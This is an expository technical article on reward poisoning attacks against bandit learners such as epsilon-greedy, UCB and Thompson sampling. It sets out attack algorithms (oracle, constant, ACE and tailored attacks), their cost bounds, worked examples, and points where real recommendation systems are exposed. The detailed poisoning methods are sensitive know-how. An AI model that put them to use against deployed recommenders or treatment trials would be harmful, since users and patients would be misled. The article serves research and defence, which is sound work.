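# Reward poisoning attacks on multi-armed and contextual bandit learners

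## Bandit learners, their attacker and the cost of an attack

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the outcome of the one it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler in front of a row of machines with unknown payout rates learns about a machine only by pulling its arm. Companies use bandit algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and search results, and the same algorithms can assign patients to treatments in a trial. The algorithms learn from the rewards they receive, so an attacker can influence their later choices by altering those rewards, which is called reward poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gave the first attacks of this kind on two popular algorithms and showed that the total change to the rewards need grow only as fast as the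 logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Arms, rewards and regret

Suppose a news site chooses one of K articles for the top slot on its homepage each time a visitor arrives. The visitor either clicks (a reward of 1) or does not (a reward of 0). The site never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different article. Each article is an arm, showing it is pulling the arm, and the algorithm that chooses is the learner. Arm i has a mean reward μ_i, here its click rate, which the learner does not know. Play lasts for T rounds, and T is called the horizon.

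Microsoft's MSN homepage has worked this way since early 2016. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the software behind it, the Decision Service, which chose among tens of articles and handled thousands of requests per second. MSN's learner was a contextual bandit because it also used features of the visitor, such as location, which the plain bandit problem doesn't include.

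The reward in any round is the arm's mean plus random noise. Most of the theory assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, after N pulls, an arm's average reward differs from its mean by x or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nx²/2σ²). Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the assumption with σ = 1/2. An article's observed click rate therefore differs from its true rate by ten percentage points or more with probability at most about 4% after 200 showings, and less than 0.1% after 400.

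Regret measures how well a learner does. It is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, and Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, write it as a sum over arms:

R(T) = Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) · E[N_i(T)]

Here μ* is the highest mean and N_i(T) is the number of times the learner pulled arm i. Suppose the site has two articles with click rates of 10% and 6%, and 100,000 visitors. In expectation, a learner loses 12 clicks if it shows the worse article to 300 visitors, and 3,988 if it shows it to all but 300.

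Those two learners illustrate logarithmic and linear regret. When the number of visitors grows from 100,000 to a million, logarithmic regret rises by only about a fifth, because the natural logarithm goes from 11.5 to 13.8. Linear regret rises tenfold. Logarithmic regret also limits the number of times the learner can pull any inferior arm to a constant times log T, divided by the gap between that arm's mean and the best mean. Algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T are called no-regret algorithms, because their average regret per round tends to zero.

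### Three rules for choosing an arm

Attackers have studied epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling more than any other learners. These learners can make different choices given the same record. Suppose the site has shown three articles a total of 100 times and is about to choose one for visitor 101. The last two columns show what UCB and Thompson sampling compute from the record.

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Empirical mean | UCB index | Thompson posterior |
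|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.62 | Beta(13, 49) |
| B | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.69 | Beta(4, 28) |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.12 | Beta(2, 10) |

**Epsilon-greedy** explores with probability ε_t by picking an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise exploits by picking the arm with the highest empirical mean. The standard schedule is ε_t = cK/t for some constant c, capped at 1, so exploration becomes rarer over time and totals roughly cK·log T rounds. With c = 1 and three articles, the exploration probability for visitor 101 is 3/101, about 3%, so the site shows A with probability 98% and B and C with probability 1% each. MSN ran the same rule with a fixed exploration rate of 33%. In theory that makes regret linear, since a third of the rounds are always random, but the news changes by the hour and a site that stopped exploring would miss the change.

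**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, involves no chance at all. After showing each article once, it gives every arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest:

index of arm i = (empirical mean of arm i) + 3σ·√(log t / N_i)

The second term is an allowance for uncertainty about the arm's mean. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly with log t when the learner doesn't, so the learner never stops pulling any arm permanently. In the table (with σ = 1/2), B and C have the same empirical mean, but C has been shown a third as often, so its allowance is 1.02 against B's 0.59, and UCB shows C. Whether or not visitor 101 clicks, C still has the highest index for visitor 102. The constant in front of the root varies between papers. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses √(8·log t / N_i) for rewards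 between 0 and 1, which makes the allowance nearly twice as large as in the table.

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution, the posterior, over each arm's unknown mean. In each round it draws one value from each posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts every arm at Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution on click rates from 0 to 1. A click adds one to the first number, and a missing click adds one to the second. Article A, with 12 clicks and 48 misses, is therefore at Beta(13, 49). If the draws for visitor 101 are 0.19 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.26 for C, the site shows C. If the visitor does not click, C's posterior becomes Beta(2, 11). A would have won with other draws, but C sometimes has the highest draw because its posterior is about twice as wide as A's.

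The draw in Thompson sampling is a guess at the click rate, not a simulated click, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against confusing the two. In the tutorial's three-armed example, Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would explore the second and third arms equally, while Thompson sampling hardly ever picks the second because it is almost certainly worse.

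For a reward anywhere between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds one step: the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward, then counts heads as a click. For normally distributed rewards the posterior is itself normal, centred on the arm's empirical mean with variance σ²/N_i. (Liu and Shroff print the centre as the empirical mean divided by σ², which agrees with this only when σ = 1.)

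### The attacker between the environment and the learner

In the standard attack the attacker sits on the path that rewards take to the learner. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner pulls an arm according to its rule.
2. The environment produces a clean reward from that arm's distribution.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the clean reward, chooses a change α_t, and passes on the poisoned reward: the clean reward minus α_t. Setting α_t = 0 leaves the round alone.
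4. The learner updates on the poisoned reward, unaware of the attacker, and goes on to the next round.

Suppose the attacker wants the site to show B. UCB shows C to visitor 101, who clicks, so the clean reward is 1. The attacker passes UCB a 0 instead, at an attack cost of 1. C's empirical mean becomes 1/11 instead of 2/11. Rangi and colleagues define regret under attack using clean rewards, so the click still counts, and the damage comes from what the site shows to later visitors.

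Jun and colleagues define an attack as successful if, in expectation or with high probability, the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, where o(T) is any quantity that grows more slowly than T. The cost must also grow more slowly than T, because an attacker free to rewrite every reward could trivially make any arm look best.

Other papers define success differently. Rangi and colleagues count an attack as successful once regret is linear. This is a weaker condition, because a learner that shows a bad article to one visitor in ten already has linear regret. For an attacker who edits a stored batch of data, Liu and Shroff require only that the learner pull the target arm in the next round with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

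### What attackers see, change and know

Rangi and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker, who sees which arm the learner pulled before altering its reward, from a weak one, who must commit to changes before the pull. Jun and colleagues contrast their setting with one by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, in which the attacker prepares a change for every arm in advance. According to Liu and Shroff, this difference explains why work on weak attackers produces robust learners while work on strong attackers finds that existing learners can be defeated. A proof of robustness against the weak attacker therefore doesn't guarantee robustness against the strong one.

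Attackers also differ in what they can change. In the basic model, the change α_t can have any size. Rangi and colleagues keep every poisoned reward between 0 and 1, so the worst the attacker can do to a click is erase it. In Liu and Lai's *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker leaves the rewards alone and changes the learner's choice before it reaches the environment. If the learner chooses A, the attacker can cause the visitor to get C instead, and the learner records C's result as A's. Attackers of contextual bandits can also alter the context that the learner sees while leaving the reward unchanged, an option that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists in its survey of earlier attacks.

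Some attackers can add fake records but cannot alter genuine ones. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that this is the realistic case for most platforms. For example, an attacker can register fake accounts to rate a restaurant but cannot overwrite the ratings from thousands of real diners. This attacker is weaker than the standard one because the genuine data stays in the record, but has more freedom because a fake diner can rate any restaurant, including one the platform did not recommend in that round.

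Online attackers decide on each change as the reward arrives, while offline attackers edit a stored batch before the learner updates on it. Liu and Shroff illustrate the offline case with a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its learner at night. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) restrict the attacker further. Their attacker may add records to the historical log that initialises the learner but can do nothing after deployment.

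An attacker who knows the mean rewards can compute how far each arm's mean lies above the target arm's and lower that arm's rewards just enough to bring it below the target. Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows σ and the learner's algorithm but has to estimate the means from the rewards it observes. Liu and Shroff's attacker does not know the algorithm either. In Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, an attacker who also knows the horizon T in advance can set the attack's one free parameter to a value that lowers the attack's cost.

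### Three ways to count the cost

The most common measure is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|α_t|. A second is the number of rounds in which the attacker changed anything. Liu and Shroff use a third in their offline attacks, the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

| Attack | Sum of absolute changes | Altered rounds | Euclidean norm |
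|---|---|---|---|
| One reward lowered by 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 rewards lowered by 0.1 each | 10 | 100 | 1 |

The two attacks have the same summed cost, but the first alters a hundredth as many rounds and the second has a tenth of the Euclidean norm. There is no fixed conversion between these measures, because it depends on how the attacker spread the changes over the rounds. The measures can also grow at different rates. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on UCB whose summed cost grows roughly as √(log T), while the learner pulls each non-target arm only about log log T times. The number of altered rounds thus grows far more slowly than the sum, which is possible because the individual changes get larger as T increases. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, no change can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of altered rounds. Even two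 costs in the same measure are therefore hard to compare when one paper bounds the rewards and the other does not.

None of the three measures quite fits injected records. A fake one-star review takes as much work as a fake three-star review, so the 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues counts the records and ignores how far their ratings are from the truth. The 2025 paper tracks both the number of records and that distance, and requires both to grow more slowly than T.

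### Where a real system is exposed

The attacker's position between environment and learner exists in real software. In a large system, separate modules choose the article, collect the click and update the learner. Agarwal and colleagues explain that rewards arrive seconds to days after the decision, often by a separate data path. In the Decision Service, the Join Service matches each reward to its decision by a shared key. For MSN, it waited ten minutes, and visitors' browsers reported clicks directly through a web interface. Jun and colleagues cite this system and name two points of attack: when the system joins the reward to the chosen arm, and when it sends the joined data to the module that updates the learner. An attacker who controls either point has all the powers that the standard protocol grants.

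An attacker may also be able to corrupt rewards more subtly, by delaying feedback instead of forging it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording a default reward, such as 0, when no feedback arrives in time. An attacker who delayed a click report past the waiting period would then turn a 1 into a 0. Their paper is about accidental data errors and reports no attack, but it notes that machine-learning theory assumes correct input data.

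Outsiders can poison rewards with fake clicks and fake reviews, and there is good evidence that people pay for these. Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews, sometimes adding a commission. The example doesn't show whether a bandit algorithm learned from those reviews. The sellers were raising the rating of their own product, whereas most published attacks on bandits lower the rewards of the other arms.

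## Why lowering the other arms' rewards is cheap

An attacker can make the target arm look best by raising its rewards, as sellers who buy five-star reviews do, or by lowering the rewards of all the other arms, which takes far less tampering. After a successful attack, the learner pulls the target arm in almost every round, so an attacker who raises that arm's rewards must alter them in almost every round. An attacker who lowers the other arms' rewards must alter a reward only when the learner pulls one of those arms, and a learner with low regret rarely pulls an arm that looks inferior.

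### The oracle attack

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. Jun and colleagues call the natural strategy in this case the oracle attack. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

α_t = max(μ_i − μ_target + ξ, 0)

from the reward, where ξ is a small positive margin. When the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker does nothing.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and the target arm B has a mean of 0.2, so A's reward gap is 0.4. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward of A, and the poisoned rewards have a mean of 0.1. For a third arm with a mean of 0.15, the attacker would subtract only 0.05 from each reward. An arm with a mean of 0.05 is already more than the margin below B and needs no change.

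The poisoned rewards have the same distribution as unaltered rewards from a problem in which A's mean is 0.1. The learner sees only the changed reward of the arm it pulled, so it can't compare that reward with the original. The proofs in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) rely on this equivalence. If the attacker fixes the changed rewards before play starts, running an algorithm under attack is the same as running it on the changed problem, so its usual regret guarantee applies to that problem. B is the best arm there, so the guarantee limits how often the learner pulls any other arm.

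### From the learner's regret to the attacker's cost

Let R(T) be the learner's regret on the changed problem, measured in poisoned rewards. Every non-target arm now has a mean at least ξ below the target's, so each pull of one adds at least ξ to the regret:

R(T) ≥ ξ · (expected number of non-target pulls)

Dividing by ξ gives

expected number of non-target pulls ≤ R(T) / ξ

The attacker pays at most the largest reward gap plus the margin on each of these pulls, and nothing on the rest. The expected attack cost is therefore at most

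(largest gap + ξ) · R(T) / ξ

With the gaps and the margin held fixed, the cost grows no faster than the learner's regret. Jun and colleagues prove that the cost is logarithmic when the regret is logarithmic. Ma and Zhou prove a version for learners that make no statistical assumption about the rewards. They use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and their attacker sets the loss of every non-target arm to 1. If the learner's regret grows as T^α and the target arm's loss always stays below 1 by at least the margin ρ, the expected number of non-target pulls and the expected cost are both at most M·T^α/ρ, where M is a constant that depends on the learner.

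Ma and Zhou point out that a better learner can therefore be attacked with less change to its rewards. Over T = 100,000 rounds, √T is 316 and log T is 11.5. Leaving constants aside, the attacker has to plan for lowering rewards in many more rounds when the learner's regret is of order √T than when it is logarithmic, and the difference widens as T grows.

If a learner keeps exploring at a constant rate, the attack's total change to rewards grows in proportion to T. Suppose a learner explores in a third of all rounds forever, as MSN's does. With two arms, it pulls the non-target arm in at least a sixth of the rounds, whatever rewards it has seen. The oracle attack, lowering each of those rewards by 0.5, would make changes totaling over 8,000 in 100,000 rounds. This doesn't meet the definition of a successful attack, but the learner is hardly safe, since it would still pull the target arm in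 up to five rounds in six.

### A worked example with UCB

The bound becomes concrete with UCB on arms A and B, with σ = 0.1 and T = 100,000. The attack puts A's mean 0.1 below B's, so UCB keeps pulling A only while A's allowance for uncertainty can make up the difference. B's own allowance is negligible after tens of thousands of pulls. If we also ignore the noise in the empirical means, UCB stops pulling A when

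3σ·√(log T / N_A) = ξ, which gives N_A = 9σ²·log T / ξ²

N_A is 0.09 × 11.5 / 0.01, or about 104. The attacker lowers A's reward by 0.5 on each of these pulls, for a total reduction of about 52. UCB pulls B in the other rounds, about 99,900 of them. Without an attack, the gap is 0.4, and by the same formula UCB pulls B six or seven times.

A wider margin makes each change bigger, but the number of pulls falls with the square of the margin, so the total change is smaller.

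| Margin ξ | Pulls of A | Change per pull | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 414 | 0.45 | 187 |
| 0.1 | 104 | 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 |

Against UCB, an attacker who uses a small margin has to change the rewards by more in total. Raising the margin stops helping once the learner pulls A only once or twice, since UCB tries every arm at the start. Jun and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knows T should let the margin grow as √(log T), which reduces the total change for K arms to the order of K·√(log T).

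Epsilon-greedy behaves differently because it explores on a schedule that does not depend on rewards. With two arms and an exploration probability of 2/t, it tries A at random about 12 times in 100,000 rounds. Once the margin is wide enough to overcome the noise, widening it further only increases the total reduction in A's rewards over these 12 pulls, which is about 6 at a margin of 0.1 and about 10 at a margin of 0.4.

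### Raising the target arm instead

To give B the same lead over A by raising B's rewards, the attacker would add 0.5 each time the learner pulled B. The learner pulls B in about 99,900 rounds, so the attacker would add a total of about 50,000, nearly a thousand times the total change needed when lowering A's rewards. Jun and colleagues note that the total change in any successful attack of this kind must grow linearly with T.

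If the attacker raises B's rewards only at the start, even by an enormous amount, later unaltered rewards pull B's empirical mean back down. To keep the mean 0.4 above its true value after N pulls, the attacker must have added 0.4·N in total, no matter when.

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, turned this into a bound. In their model each arm belongs to a self-interested party, such as a restaurant that offers discounts to get better ratings, and each party can change only its own arm's rewards, up to a total budget B. Under UCB, an arm whose mean lies Δ below the best gets an expected number of pulls of at most

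max(3B/Δ, 81σ²·log T/Δ²) + 3

They also show that the arm's best strategy is to use its whole budget the first time the learner pulls it. In the example, a budget of 52 used this way gets the target arm at most about 393 of the 100,000 pulls, while the same budget used to lower the other arm's rewards gets it all but 104.

Feng and colleagues prove that for UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, regret is at most of the order of the total budget or K·log T, whichever is larger. The result covers any pattern of changes, including downward ones, as long as nobody lowers the best arm's rewards. An attacker with a small budget can therefore cause large regret in these learners only by lowering the best arm's rewards. A seller could do this by posting bad reviews of the market leader, but not by improving his own ratings.

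Lowering the other arms' rewards usually has a lower attack cost than raising the target arm's, but Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an exception. Their attacker can only add records before deployment, and every fake reward must lie in the valid range. If the target arm's mean is already close to the lowest possible reward, no number of fake records can push a competitor's mean clearly below it. They prove that any attack on UCB whose cost is optimal to leading order must then use a non-vanishing share of its records to promote the target arm.

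### The constant attack

An attacker who doesn't know the reward gaps could subtract the same constant A from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that, against a learner with logarithmic regret, this attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap.

If A is larger than every gap, each non-target mean drops below the target's, and the earlier argument from regret still applies, so the expected total reduction in rewards is of order A·log T. If A is smaller than the largest gap, the arm with that gap still has a higher mean than the target. The learner therefore pulls that arm, or another whose mean is still above the target's, in almost every round, and the attacker subtracts A each time. Even if A is only slightly too small, the attack fails and the total reduction grows linearly in T. If A equals the largest gap, the arm with that gap ties with the target, and low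 regret no longer forces the learner to prefer the target.

Jun and colleagues simulated both cases with two arms whose means were 1 and 0, with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. With A = 1.2, epsilon-greedy and UCB pulled the target arm in almost every round. With A = 0.8, which is below the gap of 1, an attacker who lowers rewards in nearly all 10,000 rounds removes a total of about 8,000 without achieving the attack's goal.

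Choosing a very large A avoids failure, but Jun and colleagues object that it lowers rewards more than necessary on arms with small gaps. They are right about epsilon-greedy, which explores those arms equally often whatever the attacker does. The objection is less clear for UCB, where a larger change also widens the margin and so reduces the number of pulls. Liu and Shroff consider a separate constant for each arm. Each constant must exceed its arm's gap, so the attacker still needs upper bounds on gaps it doesn't know.

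When rewards have a known minimum, the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards without estimating their means. Rangi and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1 and replace every non-target reward with 0, so the margin is the target arm's own mean. Against a learner with UCB's regret bound, the expected total change to the rewards is at most of the order of (K − 1)·log T/μ_target². This bound is four times as large for a target with a click rate of 6% as for one with 12%. Rangi and colleagues concede that the attack may pull rewards down "too much", and the attacker can't use it without a known minimum.

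### Estimating the gaps with ACE

Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE) replaces the guessed constants with estimates that the attacker updates during play. The attacker needs to know only the noise parameter σ and the number of arms K.

1. In every round the attacker records the clean reward before changing it. The average of these rewards for arm a, written μ̂_a(t), is an estimate of that arm's true mean. The learner has only the average of the poisoned rewards.

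2. The attacker computes how far each estimate could be from the truth. After n pulls of an arm, the confidence width is

   β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn² / 3δ) )

   where δ is the probability of error that the attacker accepts.

3. If the learner pulled the target arm, the attacker passes the reward on unchanged.

4. If the learner pulled another arm a, the attacker subtracts

   max( μ̂_a(t) − μ̂_target(t) + β(N_a(t)) + β(N_target(t)), 0 )

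The first two terms in step 4 estimate the difference between the means. The two widths allow for the estimate for a being too low and the estimate for the target being too high.

The logarithm in β(n) makes the widths valid for all arms and all rounds at once. By the sub-Gaussian bound, the estimate for one arm after n pulls is off by β(n) or more with probability at most 6δ/(π²Kn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so adding these probabilities over every n and all K arms gives exactly δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean stays within β(n) of its estimate in every round, and every change the attacker makes is larger than the true gap.

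For arms A and B with δ = 0.05, the changes look like this if the attacker's estimates happen to be exactly right:

| Pulls of A | Pulls of B | β for A | β for B | Change to A's reward | Excess over the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The attacker overpays at first, when it knows little, and approaches the true gap of 0.4 as the data accumulate.

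Theorem 4 in Liu and Shroff's paper states what this achieves. Let δ be below 0.5, and suppose that the learner's regret is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, and the total cost is at most of the order of

Σ_{a ≠ target} (gap of a + 4β(1)) · log T

The probability is 1 − 2δ because the attacker's confidence widths and the learner's regret bound can each fail with probability up to δ. The term 4β(1) comes from replacing all later widths with the first, which is the largest. In the example this term is 1.25, so the theorem allows for changes of up to 1.65 per pull of A, although the actual changes soon fall below 0.6.

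### What the claim of universal vulnerability assumes

Liu and Shroff conclude that no bandit algorithm is immune to ACE, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that the learner has O(log T) regret. A learner that picks arms at random and ignores all rewards is immune, but its regret is linear. The conclusion therefore applies to learners that find the best arm quickly whatever the mean rewards are. Such a learner must also do well when the target arm is best, and the attacker makes that arm appear best. Robust algorithms give up some of this performance, face a weaker attacker or use information that the attacker cannot alter.

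Even for good learners, the proof for ACE has a weak point. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) observe in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* that the poisoned rewards under ACE are not stationary. The attacker's estimates and widths change during play, so A's poisoned mean drifts up towards B's, and a regret guarantee for arms with fixed means need not hold. The oracle attack doesn't have this problem, because it always subtracts the same amount from a given arm.

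The bound on non-target pulls divides the learner's regret by a fixed margin. ACE has no fixed margin because its excess shrinks, as the table shows. Against UCB, the excess falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pulls, and so does UCB's allowance for uncertainty. The calculation that gave 104 pulls for the oracle attack therefore doesn't give a logarithmic number for ACE.

Two later variants address parts of this. Rangi and colleagues subtract twice the estimated gap, which again includes confidence widths. An arm whose true mean is 0.4 above the target's then ends up at least 0.4 below it. The rewards still drift, but the margin no longer vanishes. The margin can be very small if some arm's mean is almost equal to the target's, and their bound on the number of altered rounds grows as the margin shrinks. Garcelon and colleagues remove the drift. They assume that every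 arm's expected reward is above 0 and at most 1, and replace each non-target reward with fresh noise of mean 0. The learner then faces a stationary problem in which a target arm is best, so the attack provably succeeds against any no-regret algorithm. However, the changes do not get smaller over time, and the proof depends on the rewards being bounded.

The claim that every good learner is vulnerable is thus well supported when the attacker knows the means or a lower limit on the rewards. For ACE with unbounded rewards, the support is partly experimental. Liu and Shroff simulated ACE against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling with two arms, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, repeating each attack 100 times. ACE made all three learners pull the target arm in nearly every round, and its total change to the rewards was small compared with the learner's loss. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling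 required less change than UCB, which Liu and Shroff attribute to UCB's continued exploration of arms that look inferior. Because ACE works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm, it had to change the rewards slightly more than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack on epsilon-greedy, and much more than their tailored attack on UCB.

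## Attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB without knowledge of the mean rewards

Epsilon-greedy and UCB store each arm's empirical mean and the number of times they have pulled it. Jun and colleagues built an attack on each algorithm that exploits the learner's reliance on averages. The attacker doesn't need to lower every reward, as long as it holds the average of each non-target arm below a ceiling. The attacker sees each reward before and after altering it, so it can compute the learner's averages exactly and make the smallest change needed.

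In the formulas below, m_i(t) is the poisoned empirical mean of arm i after round t, S_i(t) is the sum of its poisoned rewards and N_i(t) is its number of pulls. The attacker never alters the target arm's rewards, so m_target(t) is an average of clean rewards. ACE uses the same confidence width β(n), which Liu and Shroff took from this earlier work. The arguments below assume that every clean average stays within β of its arm's true mean, an assumption that fails with probability at most δ.

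### The attack on epsilon-greedy

Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker makes sure that afterwards

m_i(t) ≤ m_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t))

If r_t is the clean reward, the smallest change that achieves this is

α_t = max( S_i(t−1) + r_t − N_i(t)·[m_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t))], 0 )

The expression in square brackets is the ceiling. The ceiling times the number of pulls is the largest total reward the arm may have, and the attacker subtracts any excess.

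Suppose again that arms A and B have means of 0.6 and 0.2 and B is the target, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The learner has pulled B 1,000 times with an average of 0.20, so the width is about 0.02 and A's ceiling is 0.16. A has had three pulls with a poisoned mean of 0.05, and a fourth, exploratory pull gives a clean reward of 0.63. A's four rewards sum to 0.78 but may sum to at most 0.64, so the attacker subtracts 0.14, much less than the reward gap of 0.4. The ceiling was lower at A's last pull, when B had only about 45 pulls, so the attacker had already removed more than the present ceiling requires. That surplus reduces the new change. Under ACE, a surplus from one round does not reduce the next change.

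The attacker sets the ceiling two widths below the target's empirical mean because that mean will change as new, unaltered rewards come in. At worst, it is one width above the true mean when the attacker sets the ceiling and one width below it later, so it can fall by less than 2β. Arm i's empirical mean doesn't change until the learner pulls that arm again.

Jun and colleagues turn this into a proof by induction that the target has the highest poisoned mean after every round. They assume that the learner starts by pulling the target once and then each other arm once. (A different order would only complicate the notation.) During those opening pulls the attacker puts each arm at least 2β(1) below the target, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds up to round t − 1. If the learner explores in round t and draws a non-target arm, the attacker pushes that arm under its ceiling and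 the other means stay the same. In any other case the learner pulls the target, either at random or because the target has the highest mean. Take any other arm i, and let s be the last round in which the learner pulled it. Then

m_target(t) > μ_target − β(N_target(t)) > μ_target − β(N_target(s)) > m_target(s) − 2β(N_target(s)) ≥ m_i(s) = m_i(t)

The chain relies on β shrinking as pulls accumulate, which is true whenever δ is at most 1/2. The target is therefore still ahead after round t, and the learner picks it in every exploitation round. No attacker who only alters rewards could do better, because epsilon-greedy's random rounds don't depend on rewards. The target also has the best average in the learner's records when play ends. In a clinical trial, researchers reading those records could draw the wrong conclusion about which treatment works.

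### What the attack on epsilon-greedy costs

The total change to an arm's rewards follows from the ceiling. After any round in which the attacker has just altered arm i, the sum of all changes to that arm so far is exactly

N_i · (clean mean of arm i − m_target + 2β(N_target))

The clean mean is at most β(N_i) above its true value, and the target's is at most β(N_target) below its own. With Δ_i for the reward gap of arm i, the total is therefore less than

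N_i · (Δ_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_target))

The target arm soon has thousands of pulls, so its confidence width is negligible. On average, the attacker ends up changing the reward by little more than the gap per pull, without having known the gap.

The number of pulls depends only on the exploration schedule, which the attacker doesn't need to know. The learner draws each arm at random an expected E = Σε_t/K times. With probability at least 1 − δ, each non-target arm gets at most E + √(3E·log(K/δ)) pulls, provided that the exploration probabilities sum to at least K·log(K/δ)/(e − 2). Jun and colleagues' first theorem combines this with the bound per pull and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For arms A and B, an exploration probability of 2/t and 100,000 rounds, the bounds are about 24 pulls of A and a total change of about 12. For the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1, the expected values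 were about 12 pulls and a total change of about 6.

For the usual schedule ε_t = cK/t, the total cost is at most of the order of

(Σ_i Δ_i)·log T + σK·√(log T)

apart from factors of log log T. The first term is the price of closing the gaps. The second comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the means, and it grows more slowly because that uncertainty shrinks with data. After N pulls the width is roughly σ/√N, so N pulls cost about σ√N extra, and N is of order log T. In a long enough run, therefore, noise hardly affects the cost of attacking epsilon-greedy.

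### The attack on UCB

The same ceiling would not be enough against UCB, which returns to an arm with a low mean once its allowance for uncertainty has grown large enough. As the target collects pulls, 2β shrinks towards zero and A's ceiling rises almost to B's mean. UCB would then need very little allowance to prefer A. The attacker therefore lowers the ceiling by a further fixed margin Δ_0:

m_i(t) ≤ m_target(t−1) − 2β(N_target(t−1)) − Δ_0

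The smallest sufficient change has the same form as before:

α_t = max( S_i(t−1) + r_t − N_i(t)·[m_target(t−1) − 2β(N_target(t−1)) − Δ_0], 0 )

UCB begins by pulling every arm once, and the attacker leaves those rewards alone.

The margin limits how often UCB can return to an arm. Suppose it pulls arm i in round t, and the attacker last enforced the ceiling on that arm in round s. The arm's mean hasn't changed since then, and the target's has fallen by less than 2β, so the target's mean is still more than Δ_0 higher. UCB prefers arm i only if the arm's larger allowance makes up for this:

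3σ·√(log t / N_i(s)) > Δ_0, which gives N_i(s) < (9σ²/Δ_0²)·log t

The pull in round t adds one to the count. Allowing for the opening pulls as well, Jun and colleagues obtain

N_i(T) ≤ 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²)·log T

for every non-target arm. UCB therefore pulls the target in all but (K − 1) times this number of rounds. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any horizon of at least 2K rounds. The failure probability is δ instead of 2δ because UCB has no random exploration that could turn out badly for the attacker.

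The same argument shows that the target is always pulled at least as often as any other arm, so its width is no larger than theirs. The total change to arm i's rewards is then at most N_i·(Δ_i + Δ_0 + 4β(N_i)). For A and B with Δ_0 = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the theorem limits pulls of A to about 105 and the total change to about 75.

With Δ_0 of the same order as σ, the cost over all arms is at most of the order of

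(Σ_i Δ_i)·log T + σK·log T

again apart from factors of log log T. Noise now has a lasting effect on the cost, because the attacker pays the margin on each of the order of log T pulls. As with the oracle attack, an attacker who knows T can bring the cost down to roughly the order of √(log T) by widening the margin.

Both proofs follow the learner's rule from round to round instead of relying on a regret guarantee, so they hold even though the poisoned means drift. Garcelon and colleagues had objected to ACE because of this drift. However, each proof covers only the algorithm whose rule it follows.

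### A run against UCB by hand

The table shows five rounds of UCB with A and B, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Δ_0 = 0.1. The clean rewards are made up but typical for means of 0.6 and 0.2.

| Round | UCB index of A | UCB index of B | Arm pulled | Clean reward | Change | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | – | – | B | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.53 | A | 0.66 | 2.24 | −1.58 |
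| 4 | −0.26 | 0.57 | B | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | −0.24 | 0.45 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

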